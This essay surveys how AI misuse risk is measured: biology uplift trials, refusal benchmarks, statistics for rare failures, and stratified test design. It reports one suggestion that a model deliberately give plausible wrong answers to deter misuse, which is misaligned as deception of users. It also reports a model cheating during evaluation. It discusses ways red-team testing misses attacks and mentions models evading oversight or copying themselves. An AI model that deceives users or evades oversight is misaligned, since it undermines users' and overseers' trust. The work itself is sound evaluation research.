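General lists are weakest as evidence of real-world uplift, because many of their items, including much of AdvBench and StrongREJECT, ask for information that is easy to find online. Refusing such questions changes little for anyone willing to search. Partial help with a specialist step may matter more, because the user may have no other source for it. BioTIER covers specialist questions, but its yes-or-no scoring has no grade for a partly useful reply.

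Anthropic's expert testers score a model on how much it adds to what people could find without it. A score of 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 2 means specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and 4 means rare insights that few experts could provide. A model can therefore answer every question and still score 0. Two chemistry experts rated Claude Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The experts generally tested a version with its safeguards removed, so refusals are unlikely to explain the disagreement.

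The size of the uplift also depends on what the model is compared with. In early trials of attack planning, Anthropic compared people using Claude with people using the internet, the most accessible alternative. Its later system card for Claude Mythos Preview measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares Beam with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. A model could show large uplift over the 2023 tools and none over Kimi K3. The older baseline is better for judging how much AI has changed the overall risk, and the newer one is better for judging how much a single release adds.

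### Better protocols on paper

AISI tested whether people without a scientific background could write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people using leading models as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Graders scored each protocol out of 10, and a score below 5 meant it lacked an essential component. AISI checked the scoring by trying selected protocols in a laboratory.

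The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 1 to 9, and 4.7 times those odds would mean a success rate of about 34 percent, with an interval of 24 to 47 percent.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on a wider range of computer-based work. Fifty-seven novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to 17 percent, an odds ratio of 4.16. On three of the four sets that allowed the comparison, novices with models outperformed experts who had only the internet.

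The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, though. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.492 alone, while novices using models scored 0.253. Testing only the model would therefore have overestimated what these users could achieve.

Models gave no clear advantage on one set of tasks, a virology design problem. Zhang and colleagues think that giving both groups the key research paper removed most of the benefit. That fits the last step of the chain, since a model adds less when the user already has a good source. However, some models refused and the team accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result harder to interpret.

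The team also reports that 89.6 percent of participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. Some may have had difficulty without mentioning it, but refusals clearly didn't prevent a large improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible wrong answer may deter misuse better than a refusal, because a determined user who is refused will know to look elsewhere. A refusal test would count that wrong answer as a failure.

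### Novices in a laboratory

Someone with a written protocol still has to carry it out successfully in the lab. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety filters, so the trial mostly measures the steps after P(answer).

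Participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

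| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. It is also the least reliable comparison, because it leaves out people who stopped attending and is one of several that the team made. But other results also favor the group with AI access, which had gone further at 21 of 22 monitored steps and finished cell culture about six days earlier. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI access multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

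The trial had little power to detect a moderate effect, so its lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. The internet group's actual rate was so low that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The result still surprised people who knew the field. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict it. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12 percent completion without models and 27 percent with them. Capability scores had given reason to expect a large effect. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, points out that OpenAI's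 o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants could use o3, among other models.

### How the two results fit together

The outcome of AISI's study was a written protocol, while the trial required working cells, DNA and virus. A large effect on written protocols can produce a smaller effect on lab results if accurate instructions are only one of several obstacles. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see techniques as well as read about them.

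The trial's interval and AISI's also overlap slightly. Multiplying the internet group's odds in the trial by AISI's estimate of 4.7 gives a completion rate of about 25 percent, or 3.8 times the observed 6.6 percent. The trial's interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is evidence against an effect that large in the laboratory. But the low end of AISI's interval, 2.8, would give a ratio of 2.5, which the trial doesn't exclude.

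Lack of manual skill is only part of the explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues looked at what participants with models did in the DNA assembly task. Of 77 people, 60 requested materials, 33 used the right components in their last attempt, 29 of those also used the right method, and 12 succeeded. The original analysis had credited 56 people with choosing the right materials, because many had requested several components that happened to include the correct ones.

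Choosing components needs no manual skill, so a good model should have been able to help, but the models often gave wrong advice. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. If the other 31 who requested materials had received a workable plan and done as well, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who found the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory, but it shows that accuracy was a major obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

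The trial's modest result may therefore not hold for newer models or other users. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In cyber misuse, an agent can often do the work itself, so users may face no equivalent of the laboratory obstacle.

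### Trials with 2026 models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | Protocols | Average critical failures |
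|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview as an agent, working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those from a control group of six people with only the internet. None would have worked as written, and the best still had two critical failures. Average quality can therefore improve a lot while the chance of success stays at zero. That chance could then rise quickly once the last few errors disappear, or if the user can correct them. The groups were small and the conditions varied, which may be why Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor.

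Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 in September suggest how much the user matters. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, planned a defense against a hypothetical crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams' plans from the generalist teams', and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. But in weapons-related tests, the model made errors, such as giving guesses as doses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them into later work.

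In Reflection's trial, novices used either Beam or Kimi K3 to plan the reconstruction of a virus. The company concluded that neither model offers material uplift, but it also says the sample was small and had a significant outlier. Such a trial can't rule out an effect. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### What each kind of test can bound

No term in the chain can exceed 1, so uplift can't exceed the smallest term. If a model answers 1 percent of a set of requests, and its refusals contain nothing useful, those requests can raise a user's chance of success by at most one percentage point per attempt. This limit is informative only when the model refuses nearly every request. The strong model in the invented example refuses 90 percent of requests, which limits its uplift to 10 percent, far above the actual 1.2 percent. A refusal test can't set a minimum for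 uplift, since a model that answers every request may add nothing to what a user could find through a web search.

| Kind of test | What it measures | What it can bound |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal test | How often the model answers | The most that the tested requests could add |
| Capability test | Whether the model can answer accurately | Roughly, the most it could add if its safeguards failed |
| Uplift study | How much better people do with the model | The likely range of uplift for those people and tasks |

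A refusal test sets a ceiling on harmful help only for the requests it includes, asked in the same way. A list of openly harmful requests sets no ceiling on help spread over several requests that each look harmless. A capability test gives only a rough ceiling, because an expert may be able to correct a faulty answer. Developers should also run capability tests in a form that refusals can't distort, such as on a version of the model without safeguards or in WMDP's multiple-choice format.

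Only an uplift study accounts for both the user and the alternatives to the model. After reviewing Anthropic's risk assessment of Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urged the company to run more evaluations with human participants. Marshall and colleagues argue that uplift studies are too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace tests of the model alone. The laboratory trial supports both views. It revealed a gap that no test of the model alone had shown, but its results came out six months after it ended. It would also have needed about 1,500 people in each group, some twenty times as many as it had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1.42-fold improvement on the internet group's 6.6 percent.

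## What a small sample says about rare failures

A refusal test can have too few requests to detect a rare failure, just as the laboratory trial had too few participants to detect a moderate effect. If a model refuses all 400 of HarmBench's text items, its measured failure rate is zero, but a model that answers one harmful request in 10,000 would probably also refuse all 400.

What we can rule out from the score depends on how the listed requests relate to the ones users will send. The most favorable assumption is that the list is a random sample of those requests. This assumption is false because HarmBench's team wrote its items by hand, but making it shows the most a list of this size could establish.

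### The rule of three

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

If a model refuses all n harmful requests in a test, the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. That bound is about 0.75 percent for 400 items. For HarmBench's 56 chemical and biological items it is about 5 percent, so a model with a perfect score on them could still answer one such request in 20.

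*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use the same rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. With an automated judge, it depends on how many successful attacks the judge detects. FAR.AI's judge missed about a third of successful biology attacks. With that miss rate, finding no failures on 400 items would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.1 percent instead of 0.75 percent.

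| True failure rate | Chance that 400 tests show no failure | Expected failures in 100,000 requests | Clean tests needed to rule the rate out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 1,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 67% | 100 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 10 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.6% | 1 | 300,000 |

If a model fails on 1 in 10,000 harmful requests, a 400-item test will usually find no failures, but 100,000 such requests will almost certainly produce at least one, and about ten on average. Ten harmful answers might be tolerable if they are insults, but even one could be too many if it gives weapons instructions.

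A clean result is still good evidence against common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how far a clean result on 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, should shift the odds between a failure rate and half that rate. The odds shift about 14-fold toward the lower rate when the two rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, but by less than 3 percent when they are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000. At rates that low, a single observed failure is much more informative than a clean result.

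### Sampling real traffic

OpenAI has tried something close to the random sample assumed above by having a new model write the next reply in conversations that users had with an earlier model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the results with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments.

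They also compared the method with a list of difficult prompts of the kind OpenAI reports in its system cards. For types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the difficult prompts, which is little better than chance. Those prompts also came from real traffic, but OpenAI had selected them because earlier models had handled them badly.

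OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its simulation's estimates of how often behaviors occurred had a median error of 1.5-fold across all the behaviors studied. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, on a form of cheating in which the model used a browser as a calculator. But the method can't measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Random sampling is therefore good at estimating how often ordinary misbehavior occurs, but it can easily miss a rare request for help with a weapon.

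### When the items resemble one another

The rule of three assumes that tests are independent, but benchmarks often contain groups of similar requests. If a model refuses one request for a fraudulent investment letter, it will probably refuse nine others like it, so those nine add little information.

The usual correction is the design effect, which Kish introduced in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains. For groups of m items,

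design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike results are within a group. It is 0 if results in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are always the same. The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect.

Suppose the 400 items cover 40 topics with 10 items each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the list is equivalent to about 108 independent items, and the upper bound rises from 0.75 percent to about 2.8 percent. Kaur points out that using an effective sample size this way is only an approximation. A beta-binomial model, which allows each topic its own failure rate, gives a bound of about 1.7 percent for the same example, still more than twice the uncorrected figure.

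Evaluators can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because the results don't vary. They have to estimate it from models that fail more often, or assume the worst case, in which ρ is 1. The 400 items then count as only 40 independent items, and the bound is 7.5 percent. AdvBench contains many near-duplicates, so the bound from a perfect score could be anywhere from 0.6 percent (counting 520 independent prompts) to about 5 percent (counting 58 distinct behaviors).

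Measured design effects vary widely. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions per underlying rule, ρ was about 0.9 and the design effect about 40, so the whole benchmark provided only as much information as about 130 independent questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a median design effect of 1.88 when comparing pairs of models on a general knowledge test, but 31.5 for one pair. Neither is a safety benchmark, so these figures show only that the correction can range from small to very large.

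### How close a refusal came to failing

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it on another try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. Two queries that each produced a refusal might have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion, but a pass-or-fail test would score them the same.

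Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that testing one answer per prompt can miss many prompts that sometimes produce harmful answers. They gave small open models the 313 StrongREJECT prompts with no attempt at evasion. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely answer to each prompt, 1.6 percent of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 random samples per prompt, 74 percent of the prompts had produced at least one harmful answer. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share rose from 1.6 percent to 64 percent.

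Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger deployment. They first convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

The logarithms are natural. A higher score means a riskier query, and the conversion spreads out probabilities that would otherwise all look like zero. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reason to expect that for the highest scores

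log S(ψ) ≈ a × ψ + b,

where a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. On a graph of log S against ψ, the riskiest queries then lie on a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Among n queries, the riskiest should have a score that about one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives the forecast:

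Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in a thousand. Their scores are −2.63 and −1.93, and the line through these two points has slope a = −3.32 and intercept b = −13.33.

| Number of queries | −log p | Score ψ | Riskiest query's p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
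| 1,000 | 6.9 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.5 | −1.24 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7 | −0.55 | 0.18 |

In this example, each tenfold increase in queries halves −log p. Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have produced no failures, yet the forecast for 100,000 queries is that one of them will have a nearly one in five chance of getting a harmful answer each time it is asked.

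Many small risks also add up. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk, is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

If the line in the example holds, the aggregate risk over 100,000 queries is about 77 percent, far above the risk from the single worst query.

### How accurate the forecasts were

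Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each. In most of the tests, the team measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling thousands of answers. This measure leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

In one setting, researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, and 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72 percent were that close.

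The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

| What the team forecast | Straight-line tail | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest query's probability | 1.67 (47-fold) | 2.37 (235-fold) |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.80 (6-fold) | 3.66 (4,500-fold) |
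| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.29 (19-fold) | 2.52 (330-fold) |

The straight-line method is clearly better, but its errors on the riskiest query are still large. If 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten and the average error was 47-fold, the other forecasts must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. A developer with a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of those large misses.

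A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The straight-line method underestimated the riskiest query's probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal method. Adding test queries also improved the straight-line method much more than it improved the baseline.

A smaller test came closer to measuring real misuse. The team sampled up to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key piece of information. Forecasts for the worst query in deployment were off by about 1.5-fold on average, compared with about threefold when assuming it would be no worse than the worst query in the test. But these deployments had at most 10,000 queries, and finding a keyword doesn't establish that an answer is useful.

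### Later tests of the method

All the models in the 2025 study date from 2024. The main later test, in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), was less favorable. Schwarzer and Niekum took real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. Their forecasts were too low for all eleven open models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

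Schwarzer and Niekum describe two ways this can happen. The highest scores may curve away from a straight line, or the test may lack a rare kind of query that appears in deployment. In one of their experiments, the most dangerous kind of prompt made up 0.32 percent of all prompts. A test set of 44 prompts would miss it 87 percent of the time, while a deployment of 891 would include at least one about 94 percent of the time. When the test misses it, the line describes only the milder prompts. They propose training the model itself to make its worst failures easier to forecast. This helped in their experiments but doesn't make the forecast more accurate for an existing model.

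Angell and colleagues addressed a different weakness, the number of samples needed to estimate elicitation probabilities. They sample answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. If the altered model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.2 and the original with probability 0.00002, each occurrence counts as 0.0001 of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original directly.

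They then used 30 percent of a set of 7,725 prompts to forecast the worst risk among the rest, with good results. But the prompts were 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions, split at random, so nearly every question would have appeared in both groups. The forecast therefore had to extend to new wordings, but not to new harms. Extending to new wordings is still hard, since ordinary rewording sometimes changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

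In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of extremely long answers from two more recent commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used a different method and did not test misuse. Their estimates varied substantially with how they generated prompts, and they caution that these do not measure how often the behavior occurs in real use.

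### Requests the sample leaves out

The rule of three, the design effect and the forecasts all assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, drawing the test prompts only from the mildest group raised the forecast's squared error from 3.08 to 13.83.

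This error has no general limit. Kaur gives the extreme case of a model whose failures all fall in a region that the test almost never samples and that users request constantly. In a less extreme case, a list omits one specialist domain, the model answers every request in that domain, and one real request in 1,000 belongs to it. The model can get a perfect score on the list and still give 100 harmful answers in 100,000 requests. Adding a million more items from the same list's domains would lower the calculated bound to 3 in a million, but the model would still give those 100 answers.

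Elicitation probabilities don't help when the test omits a domain, because a model can be extremely reliable on every query in the test and have no safeguards in the missing domain. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 answered most of the prompts on BioTIER's neglected theme, and no forecast based on the other hazardous prompts could have revealed that the theme existed.

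## How to sample a space of harms

Test designers can support claims about unlisted harms only if they first describe the range of harms they care about and then sample from it. Opinion pollsters do this by dividing a list of voters into groups and drawing people from each. Designers of refusal lists more often start by collecting requests. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed document their blind spots.

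### Describing the space

Nobody has a complete list of harmful requests, so an evaluator has to describe them using a few dimensions. Here is one possible set.

| Dimension | Example values |
|---|---|
| Actor | Novice, trained professional, expert team |
| Goal | Harassment, fraud, cyberattack, chemical weapon, biological weapon |
| Step of the harmful process | Planning, obtaining materials, production, use, avoiding detection |
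| Kind of help | Explaining, troubleshooting, doing the task |
| Form of the request | Single question, attached file, long conversation, agent task |

These values give 3 × 5 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 900 combinations. Some make no sense, since harassment rarely requires materials, but hundreds remain, too many to test each one thoroughly. If all 900 were possible, 25 well-chosen requests would be enough to include every pair of values, such as troubleshooting and a long conversation, at least once. Such a test can reveal a weakness that appears whenever two features occur together, but it has too few requests to measure how often the model fails.

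To measure rates, the evaluator merges the combinations into strata, groups of requests that should each get a separate result. HarmBench has similar groups, based only on the category of harm and the form of the request. Marshall and colleagues also recorded how much skill each BioTIER prompt implied and which type of biological agent it involved, and wrote more prompts where they found gaps.

Subject labels alone can make poor strata. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which prompts labeled "violent wrongdoing" split into separate clusters, including operational planning and role-play in a story. A model could refuse nearly all the prompts in one cluster and answer most of those in another, and a single refusal rate for the label would hide the difference.

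### What existing taxonomies leave thin

Most evaluators use an existing taxonomy. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorted ten earlier datasets into one scheme and found them heavily weighted toward subjects such as fraud and sexual content. Its own list has 44 categories, with ten prompts each, in four domains: hate speech (5 categories), crimes and torts (19), potentially inappropriate topics (15) and unqualified advice (5).

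SORRY-Bench gives every category the same number of prompts, which fixes one imbalance but creates another. Biological and nuclear weapons share a category with drugs, bombs and guns, so together they get ten prompts, the same number as promoting a religion. Cyber misuse gets two categories and 20 prompts. The benchmark is more thorough about how requests are phrased, because Xie and colleagues also rewrote every prompt in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings and other languages.

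*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) covers far more categories, with 5,694 prompts for a taxonomy whose four levels have 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. That is about 18 prompts for each of the 314 narrowest categories, but two-thirds of the prompts are rewordings, so each category has only about six original requests.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) extracts 314 categories from eight government policies and 16 company policies. Of these, 38 concern systems and operations, 79 content safety, 52 society, and 145 legal matters and rights. The last group includes 72 privacy categories and 60 discrimination categories. These numbers are so high because the taxonomy combines each of three discriminatory activities with each of 20 protected characteristics, and does much the same for privacy. Adding a 21st characteristic would create three more categories without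 adding a new kind of danger.

The paper also leaves out the policies companies use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, because it covers rules about what users may do. That choice makes sense for comparing company rules with laws, but it excludes the documents in which companies discuss biological and cyber risks in the most detail.

MLCommons made the opposite tradeoff, with few categories and many prompts in each. The official test described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) has 12 hazard categories with 1,000 prompts each. One category covers CBRN and high-yield explosive weapons, which leaves about 200 prompts for each of the five weapon types if they are evenly split. Cybercrime appears only as one of six examples under nonviolent crimes. The test does vary the actor, with half of its prompts from naive users and half from "knowledgeable" users,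 who know a little about AI safeguards but not about chemistry or hacking. Neither group represents an expert attacker.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI starts from severe harm. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, providers of the most capable models must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offense, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control concerns the model's own behavior more than misuse. Providers must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives examples ranging from major accidents to damage to democratic processes.

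| Taxonomy | Broadest level | Finest level | Prompts per finest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 4 | 44 | 10 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 4 | 314 | About 18 |
| AILuminate, official test | 3 | 12 | 1,000 |
| EU code, specified risks | 4 | 4 | None |

How complete a benchmark looks depends on which taxonomy it is compared with. Zeng and colleagues report that HarmBench covers 12 of AIR's 45 mid-level categories, while SALAD-Bench, which combines eight earlier datasets, covers 32. They also say HarmBench focuses uniquely on catastrophic risks, so someone who cares mainly about the EU's four risks might prefer it despite its narrower coverage.

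*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU code. On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2 percent concerned reliability. No question tested whether a model could evade oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. These results are limited evidence about misuse tests, because the six benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and bias, and none is a list of harmful requests.

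### Oversampling rare and severe harms

After defining the strata, the evaluator has to decide how many items to put in each. Matching the proportions in real use would leave too few items in the catastrophic strata. If one harmful request in 1,000 concerns a catastrophic domain, a random sample of 1,000 harmful requests will contain one such request on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none.

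The alternative is to oversample the rare stratum and correct for this afterwards. If W is a stratum's share of real harmful requests and f is the model's failure rate in it, then

overall failure rate = sum over all strata of W × f.

Suppose a test has 500 catastrophic requests and 500 ordinary ones, and the model fails on 10 percent of the catastrophic requests and 2 percent of the ordinary ones. The raw average is 6 percent, which describes neither group. If catastrophic requests make up 0.1 percent of real use, the weighted rate is 0.001 × 10% + 0.999 × 2%, or about 2.01 percent. This is the right failure rate for real use, but it would rise only to about 2.1 percent if the model failed on every catastrophic request. The evaluator therefore needs to publish the rate for each stratum as well.

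Severity can also guide the allocation. To estimate total expected harm as precisely as possible, the number of items in a stratum should be proportional to

W × severity × √(f × (1 − f)).

The square root measures how much results vary within the stratum. If 0.1 percent of requests are catastrophic, each does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary request, and results vary equally in both strata, the catastrophic stratum should get about 91 percent of the items. HarmBench gives 14 percent of its items to chemical and biological harms.

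Yu and colleagues show how much prevalence can matter. For each subject, they multiplied the share of AIR-Bench requests that Claude 3 Haiku did not refuse by the subject's frequency in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

| Category | Refused | Share of real queries | Requests not refused, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
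| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The last column follows from their formula and inputs. For the bottom two rows, they print about 11,500 and 1,200 instead, which appear to be errors and wrongly put violence ahead of sexual content. With either set of figures, refusal rates within about 17 points of each other correspond to exposures that differ several hundredfold. The method also assumes that real queries on a subject resemble the benchmark's, but many real queries are probably milder.

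Within each stratum, a random draw from a larger pool is better than a hand-picked list of examples. MLCommons had three suppliers write roughly equal numbers of prompts for every category and drew its test sets at random from the combined pool. Random sampling makes the test set representative of the pool, but the pool may still differ from what attackers would ask. Evaluators can compare the pool with real traffic for common harms, but the rarest harms have too little traffic for this comparison.

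### Predicting a category that nobody tested

A stratified test can also give an estimate for a category it doesn't include. The usual tool is a random-effects model, which treats the tested categories as a sample from a larger population of categories.

Suppose an evaluator has measured a model's refusal rate r precisely in each of seven categories. Since rates can't exceed 100 percent, the evaluator converts each one to log-odds, ln(r / (1 − r)), and finds that the seven values have a mean m of 2.5 and a standard deviation s of 1.0. Converting the mean back gives a refusal rate of about 92 percent for a typical category. With k categories, the 95 percent interval for that typical category is

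m ± t × s / √k,

and the 95 percent interval for a single new category is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k).

The multiplier t is a standard statistical value, 2.447 for seven categories. This gives log-odds of 1.58 to 3.42 for the typical category and −0.12 to 5.12 for a new one. The table converts these ranges to refusal rates and shows the ranges the evaluator would get by testing more categories and finding the same mean and spread.

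| Categories tested | Typical category | One new category |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 83% to 97% | 47% to 99% |
| 45 | 90% to 94% | 61% to 99% |
| Unlimited | 92% | 63% to 99% |

A developer who tested seven categories could correctly report a refusal rate of 92 percent for a typical category, with an interval of 83 to 97, and then see the model refuse only half of the requests in the next category. Testing more categories soon makes the estimate for a typical category precise, but it can't narrow the interval for a new category much, because refusal rates differ between categories. Testing more items per category wouldn't help either.

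Even the wide interval depends on the categories being interchangeable, meaning that before testing, the evaluator has no reason to expect the new category to differ from the others in a particular direction. Catastrophic domains probably violate this assumption. Developers build filters for them, which raises refusal. FAR.AI found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's service blocked almost nothing in four domains but had a near-perfect block rate in biology, which a statistical model fitted to those four domains would not have predicted. Requests from specialists are also harder to recognize as dangerous, which lowers refusal. Both effects can occur in the same domain, so the evaluator may not know whether the prediction is too high or too low.

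Differences in policy can also produce outliers. Zeng and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3 models refused more than 90 percent of requests in most categories that Anthropic's rules restrict, but less than 20 percent of requests for advice in regulated industries such as medicine and law. In the example above, a category with a 20 percent refusal rate would be nearly four standard deviations below the mean, which should almost never happen.

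An evaluator could add such differences to the statistical model, for instance by recording whether a domain has its own filter. But there are too few catastrophic domains to estimate the effect well. It is safer to test each one directly and use the prediction only for more ordinary harms.

### Holding out whole strata

The best way to check such a prediction is to keep some strata secret. The evaluator might publish descriptions of 30 strata, withhold those of another 10 chosen at random, and compare a model's results on the two groups. If the model does much better on the published strata, its developer has probably trained it for the test.

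Results from the hidden strata can also be generalized to other strata. Suppose a model refuses at least 80 percent of requests in each of the ten hidden strata. If only 74 percent of all such strata met that standard, ten chosen at random would all meet it about 5 percent of the time. The evaluator can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at least 74 percent of strata meet the standard. Making the same claim about 95 percent of strata would take 59 hidden strata that all meet it. The number of strata limits how strong this claim can be, just as the number of items limits claims about a single stratum.

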